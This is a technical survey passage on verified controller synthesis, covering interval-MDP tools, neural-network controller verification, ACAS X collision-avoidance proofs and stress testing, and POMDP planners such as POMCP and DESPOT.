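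The finished controller is a lookup table that lists an input and two probabilities for each cell. For the vehicle, it takes up about 0.6 megabytes. At run time, the vehicle only has to measure its position and heading, find its cell and apply the listed input.

### What the grid costs

The target covers 2,178 of the 7,938 cells and the forbidden strip covers 198. That leaves 5,562 cells in which the controller has to act. The matrix of lower bounds has one entry for each starting cell, destination cell and input, and each entry takes eight bytes:

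5,562 × 5,562 × 30 × 8 bytes = 7.42 gigabytes

This matches the 7.4 gigabytes in the competition report. A second matrix of the same size holds the upper bounds. On a desktop Intel i9-12900 processor, IMPaCT took 853 seconds to compute the lower bounds and 1,151 seconds for the upper bounds. It took another 16 minutes to compute the probabilities of reaching the target or failing. Synthesis then took 136 seconds, less than 5% of the total.

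The competition report gives the heading step for this run as 0.2 radians, but 7,938 cells and 30 inputs match only the coarser version of the benchmark, whose step is 0.4. The finer version has 35 headings, which give 15,435 cells, and 11 speeds and nine steering angles, which give 99 inputs. The same calculation gives 92.6 gigabytes per matrix, matching the figure Wooding and Lavaei report. They ran this version on a server with two terabytes of memory, where synthesis alone took 5,933 seconds.

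| Grid | Cells | Inputs | Memory for one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, coarser version | 7,938 | 30 | 7.4 GB |
| Vehicle, finer version | 15,435 | 99 | 92.6 GB |
| Coarser version with every cell width halved | 63,504 | 30 | 475 GB (calculated) |
| Full seven-variable vehicle, 5 to 7 cells per variable | 157,500 | 25 | About 5,000 GB (calculated) |

Halving every cell width splits each cell into eight. The matrix covers pairs of cells, so it becomes 64 times larger. Each additional variable multiplies that factor by four. A model with many variables therefore needs a very crude grid. Wooding and Lavaei built a model with 14 variables in 28 minutes, but they divided each variable into just two intervals, which gave 16,384 cells.

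IMPaCT computes a lower bound on the probability of success for every grid cell, but the competition report doesn't give these bounds for the vehicle model. Readers therefore can't tell whether the controller is guaranteed to succeed at least 95% of the time or only 5%.

### The full vehicle in IntervalMDP.jl

The three-variable vehicle is a reduced version of a benchmark with seven variables. One tool, *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024), attempted the full version. It solves interval MDPs on ordinary processors or graphics cards. For the 2025 competition, it divided the seven variables into 157,500 cells and used 25 inputs. A matrix of the kind IMPaCT uses would have needed about five terabytes for each set of bounds at that size.

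IntervalMDP.jl needed 3.03 gigabytes because it used decoupled intervals. If the noise acts on each variable independently, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of seven probabilities, one for each variable. The program can store bounds on each of the seven separately and combine them during the sweeps. The grid has between five and seven divisions per variable, plus one for leaving the permitted range, which makes 46 in total. Storing two eight-byte bounds for each of the 46, for every cell and input, takes 157,500 × 25 × 46 × 16 bytes, or 2.9 gigabytes, which is close to the reported figure.

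Constructing the model took more than five hours and synthesis took about 25 hours, but the guaranteed probability of success was zero. A cell counts as part of the target only if it lies entirely inside the target. Each cell was four units wide in both position coordinates, so none qualified. The reduced benchmark avoids this problem because the target's inner edges lie on cell boundaries. Moving the grid lines might also help with the full vehicle model, but only if the cells are small enough to fit inside the target.

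The tool did much better on a patrol robot with two position variables. Using 1,681 cells and 441 inputs, it guaranteed success with an average probability of 99.98%. This took about 20 seconds and 389 megabytes of memory. IMPaCT needed more than 20 minutes and 8.84 gigabytes per matrix on a grid of the same size, even though it ran on a newer processor.

### Removing variables, recomputing entries and doing without cells

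SySCoRe, a MATLAB toolbox, reduces the number of variables before it builds a grid. One competition benchmark describes a building's heating with seven variables, and the controller has to keep one zone within half a degree of 20°C for six steps. SySCoRe replaced the seven variables with two and divided those into nine million cells. It finished in 71 seconds, with a guaranteed success probability of up to 0.973.

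The guarantee has to account for the differences between the two models. SySCoRe pairs the random disturbances in one with those in the other, then proves that their outputs stay within a certain distance of each other, except with a small probability at each step. It accounts for both that distance and that probability when it computes the lower bound. IntervalMDP.jl kept all seven variables, used 4.9 million cells and took 6,396 seconds for synthesis, but its guaranteed probability was below one in ten billion. The comparison is only approximate, because the competition report notes some confusion about which equations define the benchmark. Reduction suits a building where a few variables largely determine the temperature in question. It would probably help less with the three-variable vehicle, because its position and heading both matter.

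*AMYTISS* (2020) presents a tool for ordinary MDPs that can save memory by recomputing transition probabilities as needed at every time step instead of storing the transition matrix. In 2025, AMYTISS solved the finer version of the three-variable vehicle model in 337 seconds on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, far less memory than the full matrix would require. The reported maximum success probability was about 0.99.

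That figure describes the grid model, and the guarantee for the vehicle itself may be much weaker. Wooding and Lavaei's error bound is the number of steps multiplied by three quantities: how sharply the noise density changes (about 0.087 for this vehicle), the volume of the state space (about 680), and the distance from a cell's centre to its corner (about 0.37). The bound is about 22 after one step. An error bound above 1 gives no information about a probability, so AMYTISS would need a sharper analysis to turn 0.99 into a guarantee for the vehicle.

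AMYTISS also works with a deadline. It found a success probability of only 81% for the patrol robot, while IntervalMDP.jl guaranteed 99.98% with unlimited time. The deadline probably explains the difference, because a robot with unlimited time can try again after missing its target.

PRoTECT doesn't use cells. It looks for a barrier certificate, which Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, present as a way to avoid the exponential growth of grids. The certificate is a function B that is never negative and meets three conditions:

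- B is at most γ wherever the system can start.
- B is at least λ everywhere in the unsafe region.
- The expected value of B rises by at most c in one step.

The system can become unsafe only if B climbs from γ or less to at least λ. Since B rises by at most c per step on average, the probability of this happening within T steps is at most (γ + cT)/λ. PRoTECT assumes that B is a polynomial and uses convex optimisation to find its coefficients. For a model of one heated room, PRoTECT took about 0.1 seconds to find a quadratic polynomial that guaranteed safety with probability 0.999.

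In the competition, PRoTECT only checked systems that had no control input left to choose, and it proved that they stayed safe, but not that they reached a goal. If the search for a polynomial fails, the system may still be safe, because a more complicated polynomial might work. Engineers also use barrier functions to filter out dangerous actions while a machine is running.

One of PRoTECT's published results can't be right for the model as printed. In a benchmark with three linked variables, the system may start with its third variable at 10, and it becomes unsafe if any variable exceeds 10.1. The printed equations add 0.1 plus symmetric noise to the third variable at every step, so at least half of the runs from that starting point fail immediately. The published result nevertheless guarantees a 75% probability of safety over five steps. Either the printed description or the problem given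 to the tool must contain a mistake, which a correct proof procedure cannot detect.

### Neural-network controllers in the 2026 competition

EasyChair's *ARCH26*, the list of papers from the 2026 competition, contains no new report on stochastic models. PRoTECT moved to the category for nonlinear systems, where, in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) applied six tools to seven benchmarks. Another category covered neural network controllers, which engineers train by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) used 12 benchmarks to test four tools that try to prove these controllers safe.

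These tools follow a whole set of states forward in time. They start with a box containing every permitted initial state and compute a set that contains every action the network could choose from there. They then use the machine's equations to compute a set containing every state it could reach before the next decision, and repeat the process. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, this proves that even in the worst case the controller is safe from every state in the initial box until the end of the period. However, each computed set has to be a little larger than the true one to guarantee that nothing is left out, and the excess can grow from step to step.

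The largest models in the 2026 set were an airplane and a quadrotor, each with 12 state variables. The quadrotor's network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and made 50 decisions over five seconds. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the controller met its altitude requirement. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial box into 1,024 smaller ones and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the result only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

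Twelve variables is far more than IMPaCT's grid could handle in any detail, but the proof also covers much less. It applies to a small box of starting states over five seconds, in a model without random noise. IMPaCT's lookup table covers every cell in the area, for an unlimited time and with noise at every step.

The networks were small, with no more than a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved problems essentially unchanged from 2025, although JuliaReach was faster, taking 14 minutes on a double pendulum instead of 40. One problem still unsolved was a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The controller appeared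 to work in simulation, but the sets that CORA computed grew too large to prove it.

The results also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. In the benchmarks, the network chooses a new action at fixed intervals, whereas immrax models it as reacting continuously. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that a controller acting every 0.05 seconds was safe, while immrax found a violation in the continuous version.

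The training method can make a controller easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compared two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained by standard reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of possible states, so that small differences in the state would affect its behaviour less. CORA verified the standard network in 412 seconds and the other in 2.3 seconds.

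## ACAS X: aircraft collision avoidance computed offline

ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, also looks up its actions in a grid computed in advance, but its grid has seven variables. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large passenger aircraft carry. RTCA, a body that sets aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor in September 2018 (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018).

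AIN's 2026 article *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* lists six variants of ACAS X. ACAS Xa is the direct replacement for TCAS, and Xo extends it to operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. Xr is for helicopters, Xu for uncrewed aircraft, sXu for small uncrewed aircraft, and Xp for smaller aircraft that only receive the position broadcasts of others. Most of the proofs and tests below concern Xa. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

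### How the table is made

The core of ACAS X is a table of scores, described in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016). The designers first model an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP. Its states record where the aircraft are, how fast they are moving and which advisory the pilot last received. Its actions are the advisories, and its probabilities describe how the two aircraft may move next. A near mid-air collision has a large negative score. Each advisory has a small negative score, because pilots may learn to ignore a system that interrupts them too often.

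A program then uses dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, to compute the expected total score of every advisory at every grid point. This computation happens once, on the ground. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state from its sensors, interpolates each advisory's score from the surrounding grid points and picks the advisory with the highest score. It has 16 vertical advisories, which range from "do not climb faster than 2,000 feet per minute" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more". It can also report "clear of conflict", which requires no action, or tell the pilot to level off between several aircraft. Further corrections account for things the MDP leaves out, such as the ground.

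The number of combinations of grid values is:

45 relative altitudes × 25 × 25 vertical speeds × 33 advisory states × 101 distances × 187 closing speeds × 37 angles = 648,591,384,375

ACAS X doesn't need to store a score for each of the 648 billion points. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes two smaller tables that the system consults in turn, one with 698,819 points and one with 38,053,125. The first number is 101 × 187 × 37, so the first table covers the horizontal geometry. It apparently estimates how soon the aircraft will be close horizontally, and the second table combines that time with the vertical variables. Together the two tables have about 39 million points.

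The resulting policy is optimal for the model but not necessarily safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 points for a near mid-air collision and one point for an advisory. The optimal policy then gives no advisory if the advisory would lower the probability of a near mid-air collision by less than one in 10,000. It can therefore allow some collisions that an advisory would have prevented. The policy is also optimal only for the probabilities and grid the designers chose.

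Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used a model checker to compute the probability of a near mid-air collision in an MDP based on ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues point out that the result relies on the MDP's simplified model of aircraft motion, and that the analysis must be repeated for every new version of the table.

### Safe regions and KeYmaera X

A proof about the real, continuous motion of the aircraft is much harder to derive from the table. The table defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in five dimensions, which give at least half a trillion cases (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*). In each case, the pilot can respond in infinitely many ways. Jeannin and colleagues therefore began without the table. For each advisory, they worked out the safe region, a set of intruder positions from which no near mid-air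 collision can happen if the pilot obeys.

Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches that speed. If the pilot does the minimum, the height gained after t seconds is:

- ½at² until the aircraft reaches its target speed v
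- vt − v²/(2a) from then on

With these figures, the aircraft reaches its target speed after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet, and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If an intruder at the same altitude is approaching head-on at a closing speed of 800 feet per second, it must not come within 500 feet horizontally before the aircraft has climbed those 100 feet. The intruder is therefore in the safe region if it starts more than about 4,940 feet away (500 + 800 × 5.55).

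A pilot who climbs harder will be above this minimum path and farther from an intruder below. Climbing harder could bring the aircraft closer to an intruder above the path, so the safe region excludes intruder positions there. If the pilot first flies level for five seconds, the standard allowance for reaction time, the required distance grows to about 8,940 feet. The full model also allows for a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay.

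The calculation is similar in three dimensions as long as both aircraft keep a constant horizontal velocity, because each then moves in a straight horizontal line relative to the other. If that line passes 300 feet to one side, it crosses the circle of radius 500 feet along a chord that extends √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet either side of its midpoint. The encounter is then equivalent to a head-on encounter with a radius of 400 feet instead of 500.

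Jeannin and colleagues proved all this in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Engineers describe such a system as a short program in a language called differential dynamic logic. In the ACAS X program, the system either keeps the current advisory or picks any new one whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot picks any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move according to differential equations for any length of time. These steps repeat any number of times. The theorem is that no run of this program contains a near mid-air collision.

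A proof of this kind needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after each repetition and rules out a collision. The safe region can serve as the invariant because an intruder that starts inside it stays there while the pilot complies. The acceleration, reaction time and other quantities are symbols in the proof, so the theorem covers every value the model's assumptions allow. One proof therefore replaces the separate cases, and engineers can reuse it for later versions of the table.

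The definition of the safe region refers to every future moment, which is convenient for the proof but makes it awkward to check whether a given state is in the region. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived inequalities that a computer can evaluate directly and proved them equivalent to the definition.

### Where the table and the regions disagree

They then checked the advisory from run 13, a development version of ACAS X, against the inequalities at each grid point. The check took about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each. A counterexample was a state where the table's advisory failed the check and another advisory would have passed.

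For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the 2015 comparison found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3% of the grid points. The remaining 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable", a category that includes states in which no advisory passes the check. The 2016 comparison counted safe and unresolvable states separately, but applied this check only to the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". It found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those states, and another 10 to 13 billion unresolvable states. The table's advisory was provably safe in the remaining 86% or so.

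These percentages count every grid point equally, even though aircraft spend very little time in most of the grid's states, so they don't measure collision risk. A failed check also doesn't prove that a collision would follow, because the safe regions are slightly too cautious and this version of the check assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later.

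Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second, more lenient test. An advisory is safeable if it is safe for a few seconds and a later advisory can still keep the aircraft apart. With this test, they found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. These are more serious because no later advisory is proven to correct them, even though a different first advisory would have been provably safe.

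Some of the cases led to design changes. In one, two aircraft approach head-on at a closing speed of 180 feet per second from 4,000 feet apart. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the other aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft will pass each other about 22 seconds later, more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory for the climbing aircraft is "do not climb". If its pilot obeys, the aircraft levels off and the intruder passes only 67 feet below it. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, and the development team began improving that part of the system.

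Another case fails the more lenient test. Two aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly, at 90 feet per second. The intruder is 300 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the lower aircraft is descending at 2,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent advisory available calls for only 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder would keep gaining on the lower aircraft. An initial advisory to climb would have resolved the conflict.

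The comparison covered only the grid points, and a different advisory can score highest between them. Suppose advisory A scores 1 at one grid point and 0 at the next, advisory B scores 0 and 1, and advisory C scores 0.6 at both. A wins at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them A and B both score 0.5 and C wins, which a check of the two grid points would miss. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification. They also assumed perfect sensors and left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight.

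They discussed with the development team how to combine the optimised table with the proof. The designers could give advisories outside the safe regions a prohibitive score when computing the table, add a similar penalty in flight, or have a separate component replace any advisory that fails the check. None of these would help in a state where no advisory is safe.

### An intruder that changes course

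The 2015 and 2016 proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Most aircraft do so most of the time, but an intruder's pilot who notices the danger will probably manoeuvre, and might turn the wrong way. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore modelled the encounter as a hybrid game, in which two players decide independently while the aircraft move continuously. The opposing player controls the intruder and can pick any advisory that the safe region permits. They proved that the pilot receiving the advisory has a strategy that avoids a near mid-air collision whatever the opponent does.

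Suppose the intruder can accelerate vertically by at most an eighth of gravity in either direction. A pilot who would otherwise have to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity now has to accelerate at three eighths. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards as hard as it can, the two aircraft still separate with a relative acceleration of a quarter of gravity, so the old safe region remains valid when the advisory refers to relative speed. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the strategy has to work without that information.

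In the model of horizontal manoeuvres, the opponent can change the closing speed at any time, up to a fixed maximum. A position counts as safe only if it is safe at every speed in that range. The model excludes cases where the intruder turns round completely and gives chase. Cleaveland and colleagues left horizontal manoeuvres out of their models of safeable advisories and did not compare the new regions with the ACAS X table.

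The game theorem is weaker in one respect, because it proves only that a suitable response exists, whereas the 2016 theorem proves that every response complying with a safe advisory avoids the intruder. A pilot who accelerates at the usual quarter of g while the intruder also climbs may be following the old instruction correctly and still not be covered by the new guarantee.

### Simulated encounters and the search for failures

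Most of the evidence about how often ACAS X fails comes from simulation. In the Monte Carlo method, engineers draw random encounters from a statistical model, run each with the collision avoidance system switched on and count the near mid-air collisions. One of the encounter models came from a large body of radar data on US airspace. Lee and colleagues reproduce results that MIT Lincoln Laboratory obtained in this way:

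| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions, US airspace model | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% |
| Near mid-air collisions, second data set | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% |
| Near mid-air collisions, third data set | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 |
| Advisories that reversed direction | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 |

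ACAS X reduced the risk by 17% to 54% with half as many alerts. With millions of encounters, chance can hardly explain the difference. But the risk with the same system varies a hundredfold between data sets, so the figures depend heavily on which encounters are simulated. They are best read as a comparison between the two systems, not as the risk of an ordinary flight.

Random simulation is a slow way to find out how a very safe system fails, so adaptive stress testing treats the search for a failure as a decision problem. At each step, the search algorithm chooses the random disturbances in the simulator, such as a pilot's decision to turn. It receives a large reward for a near mid-air collision and penalties for the distance between the aircraft when they miss and for improbable disturbances, so it looks for the most likely route to a failure.

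Lee and colleagues couldn't see the internal state of ACAS X because they had only a compiled copy. Their algorithm therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the algorithm could return to a promising encounter and vary what happened next. The algorithm used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and samples the promising branches more often.

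The algorithm found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a comparison with equal computing time on a laptop, ordinary random simulation found none. The algorithm was steering each encounter towards a collision, and many of the results were extremely improbable, so the 18% isn't a failure rate. In one of these encounters, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft.

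The search also revealed a problem in the coordination between aircraft. When two equipped aircraft meet, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. With three aircraft, each pair exchanges its own messages. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages, followed the same climb rate, and gained no vertical separation. The development team already knew about the problem and was working on it. The KeYmaera X proofs could not have revealed it because they cover only one intruder and no coordination.

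Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to look for encounters where only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it alerts later than TCAS. Alerting later avoids unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

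Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't prove there are no failures, because the algorithm may miss one. However, their simulator ran the actual software, with aircraft that turned and pilots who responded late. The proofs use a simpler model of the aircraft but cover infinitely many flight paths. The ACAS X team's simulations also independently found one of the "do not climb" problems that the comparison with the safe regions had revealed.

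### Neural networks in place of the table

The table for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, was too large for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes neural networks that approximate the table's scores, and reports that they performed as well as the table in simulation. Researchers most often use a set of 45 networks, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one for each advisory's score. Each network has 13,305 parameters, and the full set has about 600,000.

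These networks became a standard test for tools that verify neural networks. Most of the work concerns open-loop properties, which relate a single input to a single output. For example, a property might require that the network never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. A proof of this property covers every input in the chosen range, but it does not establish what happens over the following minute, when each advisory changes the aircraft's position and thus the next input. A network could satisfy many such properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of advisories.

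Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. They rounded the aircraft's state to a finite set of values before passing it to the networks, then worked backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. They found that the system was unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant responses to advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. Failure under such favourable assumptions is serious because a real system also has to cope with easy encounters. The result applies to the compressed early prototype and doesn't show that the original table or the later standard is unsafe.

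One way to connect the two kinds of proof is to start from a set of actions already known to be safe, called a control envelope. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the logic behind KeYmaera X to prove that a controller is safe for unlimited time if its actions stay within the envelope. The remaining task is to show that the network's output for each individual input stays within the envelope. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* instead replaces the networks with decision diagrams, the compressed graphs that model checkers also use.

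### What the proofs cost

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) reports that the ACAS X proof took considerable manual effort. Much of the difficulty was in the arithmetic. KeYmaera X reduces a claim about moving aircraft to formulas about real numbers, which a standard algorithm, quantifier elimination, can in principle decide. But the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and the ACAS X formulas had 18. People had to split the formulas into cases and simplify them by hand until the algorithm could finish.

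Cleaveland and colleagues give the size of each of their proofs and the time a computer needed to check it:

| What the proof covers | Intruder | Proof steps | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory safe forever | Flies straight | 163 | 18 s |
| Advisory safe forever | Manoeuvres vertically | 196 | 35 s |
| Advisory safe forever | Manoeuvres horizontally | 242 | 35 s |
| Advisory safe for a limited time | Flies straight | 540 | 112 s |
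| Advisory safe for a limited time | Manoeuvres vertically | 724 | 319 s |
| Safeable advisory | Flies straight | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| Safeable advisory | Manoeuvres vertically | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

Checking a finished proof takes half an hour at most, so nearly all of the work is in finding it. Moving from advisories that are safe forever to safeable ones made the proofs more than ten times longer. The last proof is shorter than the previous one partly because the team had learned from the earlier case how to organise it.

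Kheterpal and colleagues automated one of the two main steps, turning the definition of a safe region into inequalities that a computer can check. They observed that when a rectangle moves along a path without rotating, two opposite corners usually trace the edges of the area it sweeps out. The slope of the path determines which two. Where the path changes from climbing to descending, a small notch lies outside both traces, and the method checks it separately. Their program derives the inequalities for two earlier case studies that had needed a lot of manual proof. It handles motion in a plane, and the proof about the aircraft's equations of motion remains a separate task.

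*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reduces the work of changing a model that already has a proof. For ACAS X, it starts from the theorem for one definition of the safe region and derives the theorem for the equivalent inequalities with little extra effort. It uses conventional symbolic methods, without an AI prover.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The aircraft were too low for TCAS to tell pilots to climb or descend. Such advisories carry their own risks near the ground, where a pilot has little room to descend.

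ACAS Xa also has such a cut-off, so replacing TCAS with it would not by itself have removed this gap. A complete proof of the table would not have removed it either, because the safe-region theorems concern what happens when a pilot follows an advisory, and the pilot receives no advisories below the cut-off.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the accident, and in February 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 recommendations. Several concern ACAS X:

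- The FAA should require the appropriate variant on newly built aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and retrofit it to existing ones.
- It should study whether ACAS Xa can safely give advisories at lower altitudes. If so, it should require the change on all these aircraft.
- It should require ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports, once that standard is published.
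- Spoken traffic alerts should include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending.

As of June 2026, Congress had not decided what equipment to require. AIN reports that the ROTOR Act had passed the Senate but failed in the House, that the ALERT Act had passed the House, and that the two chambers were negotiating. Both bills would require more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilot. For ACAS X, the ALERT Act would only set up a committee to consider whether more types of aircraft need ACAS Xa, and the ROTOR Act would only have the FAA draw up an action plan.

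US rules require ACAS Xa only on new aircraft types, not on new aircraft built to an older design. European authorities have approved it, but no airline there uses it yet. Cam Morast, a product manager at the avionics maker ACSS, told AIN that without a new mandate ACAS Xa would not enter service until between 2035 and 2040. ACSS plans to certify the version for uncrewed aircraft in 2027 and the one for helicopters around 2029.

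## Robots with incomplete observations: Monte Carlo planners, Storm and PAYNT

The ACAS X table lists scores for each state, so it works only if the sensors can roughly determine the state. A vehicle driving through a crowd can measure where people are, but not where they intend to go. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes an autonomous golf cart that drove among many pedestrians while a POMDP planner chose its actions in real time.

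Monte Carlo planners sample possible futures and pick one action at a time. They have worked on simulated problems with about 10^56 states. The model checker Storm and the synthesis tool PAYNT instead compute a whole finite-state controller before deployment, along with its value on the model, but they can only solve much smaller problems.

### POMCP

Silver and Veness introduced POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning) in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). POMCP needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how good or bad the outcome is.

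POMCP represents its belief as a collection of particles, each a possible state. For example, after the robot on the coloured grid attempts its three moves to the right, about 729 of 1,000 particles are at the far end of the row. After each real action, POMCP picks a particle at random and simulates the same action from it. If the simulated observation matches the real one, POMCP adds the resulting state to a new collection. It repeats this until the new collection is full.

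Unlikely states can disappear from the collection. The probability that the robot is still in its starting cell after the three moves is 0.001, but more than a third of the time none of the 1,000 particles will be in that cell. The planner then treats it as impossible for the robot to be there. In their larger experiments, Silver and Veness reduced this problem by adding altered copies of existing particles.

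To choose an action, POMCP builds a tree of histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. For each history h, it stores the number of simulations that have passed through it, N(h), and their average total reward from that point on, V(h). Each simulation starts from a random particle. Within the tree, it takes the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) + c × √(log N(h) / N(ha))

where ha is the history h followed by the action a. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, and the second favours actions the program has rarely tried. Suppose that one action has an average of 5 after 90 simulations and another has an average of 3 after 10. With c = 10, they score about 7.3 and 9.8, so the program tries the second action again. With c = 1, they score about 5.2 and 3.7, and it stays with the first.

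Once a simulation leaves the tree, the program picks the remaining actions by a simple rule, such as choosing at random. It then adds one node to the tree and updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, the robot executes the action with the best average at the root and receives a real observation. The program keeps the part of the tree that agrees with this observation and starts searching again.

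Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. On a rover problem with 247,808 states, POMCP did as well with four seconds of computation as the solver SARSOP did with about 1,000 seconds in advance. The problem with 10^56 states was a version of Pac-Man in which the player can't see the whole maze. With some hints about good moves, POMCP scored over 300 points, compared with 230 for a planner that used the same simulations without a tree.

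### DESPOT

Before each search, DESPOT draws a fixed set of scenarios, usually 500. Each scenario consists of a start state and a list of random numbers that determine the outcome of every chance event. On the coloured grid, for example, a move could succeed whenever the next number is below 0.9. Any sequence of actions then has only one outcome in each scenario, so the planner can compare all policies on the same scenarios.

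This keeps the tree small even when there are many possible observations. In one of Ye and colleagues' test problems, a robot with a laser range finder chases a target. The robot has five actions and about 1.5 million possible sensor readings. A full tree would have about 56 trillion nodes at a depth of two steps, whereas a tree built from 500 scenarios has at most 12,500 at that depth.

DESPOT builds only part of this smaller tree. For each node, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the best policy from there. The lower bound comes from simulating a simple default policy. The upper bound can come from solving an easier version of the problem, such as one in which the robot sees the true state. The search follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation where the bounds leave the most uncertainty. It expands the tree there and updates the bounds on the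 way back to the root. It stops when the gap at the root is small enough or time runs out.

A policy chosen for 500 particular futures may do badly in others. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the policy's size from its estimated value, so it chooses a simple policy unless a more complicated one does clearly better.

With one second per action, DESPOT scored −8.45 on the laser problem and POMCP scored −19.58. Their scores were close on a version of Pac-Man, with 318 for DESPOT and 294 for POMCP. DESPOT is still in use, as the basis of Chakraborty and colleagues' 2026 hybrid of sampling and model checking.

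### What the planners' theorems guarantee

Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, provided that the belief is exact and the exploration constant c is suitable. Ye and colleagues showed that convergence can be extremely slow even in a problem with only ten states. In their example, a person crossing a dark bridge receives no observations and can move forward, move back or call for rescue. Moving forward is best, with an average score of −7.40, but POMCP called for rescue immediately and scored −20.

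The default policy in this test was to call for rescue immediately, and rescue costs more the farther the person has walked, so a simulation that takes one step forward and then follows the default policy looks worse than calling at once. POMCP would have to try many forward steps in a row to find the benefit of crossing, and its early averages make it less likely to do so. There are fewer than 180,000 action sequences of up to ten steps, so a program could have checked them all. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of a problem's difficulty for a sampler.

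The main theorem about DESPOT holds for a finite number of scenarios. With high probability, the policy DESPOT finds is nearly as good as any small policy, if there are enough scenarios for a policy of that size. In the worst case, the required number of scenarios grows exponentially.

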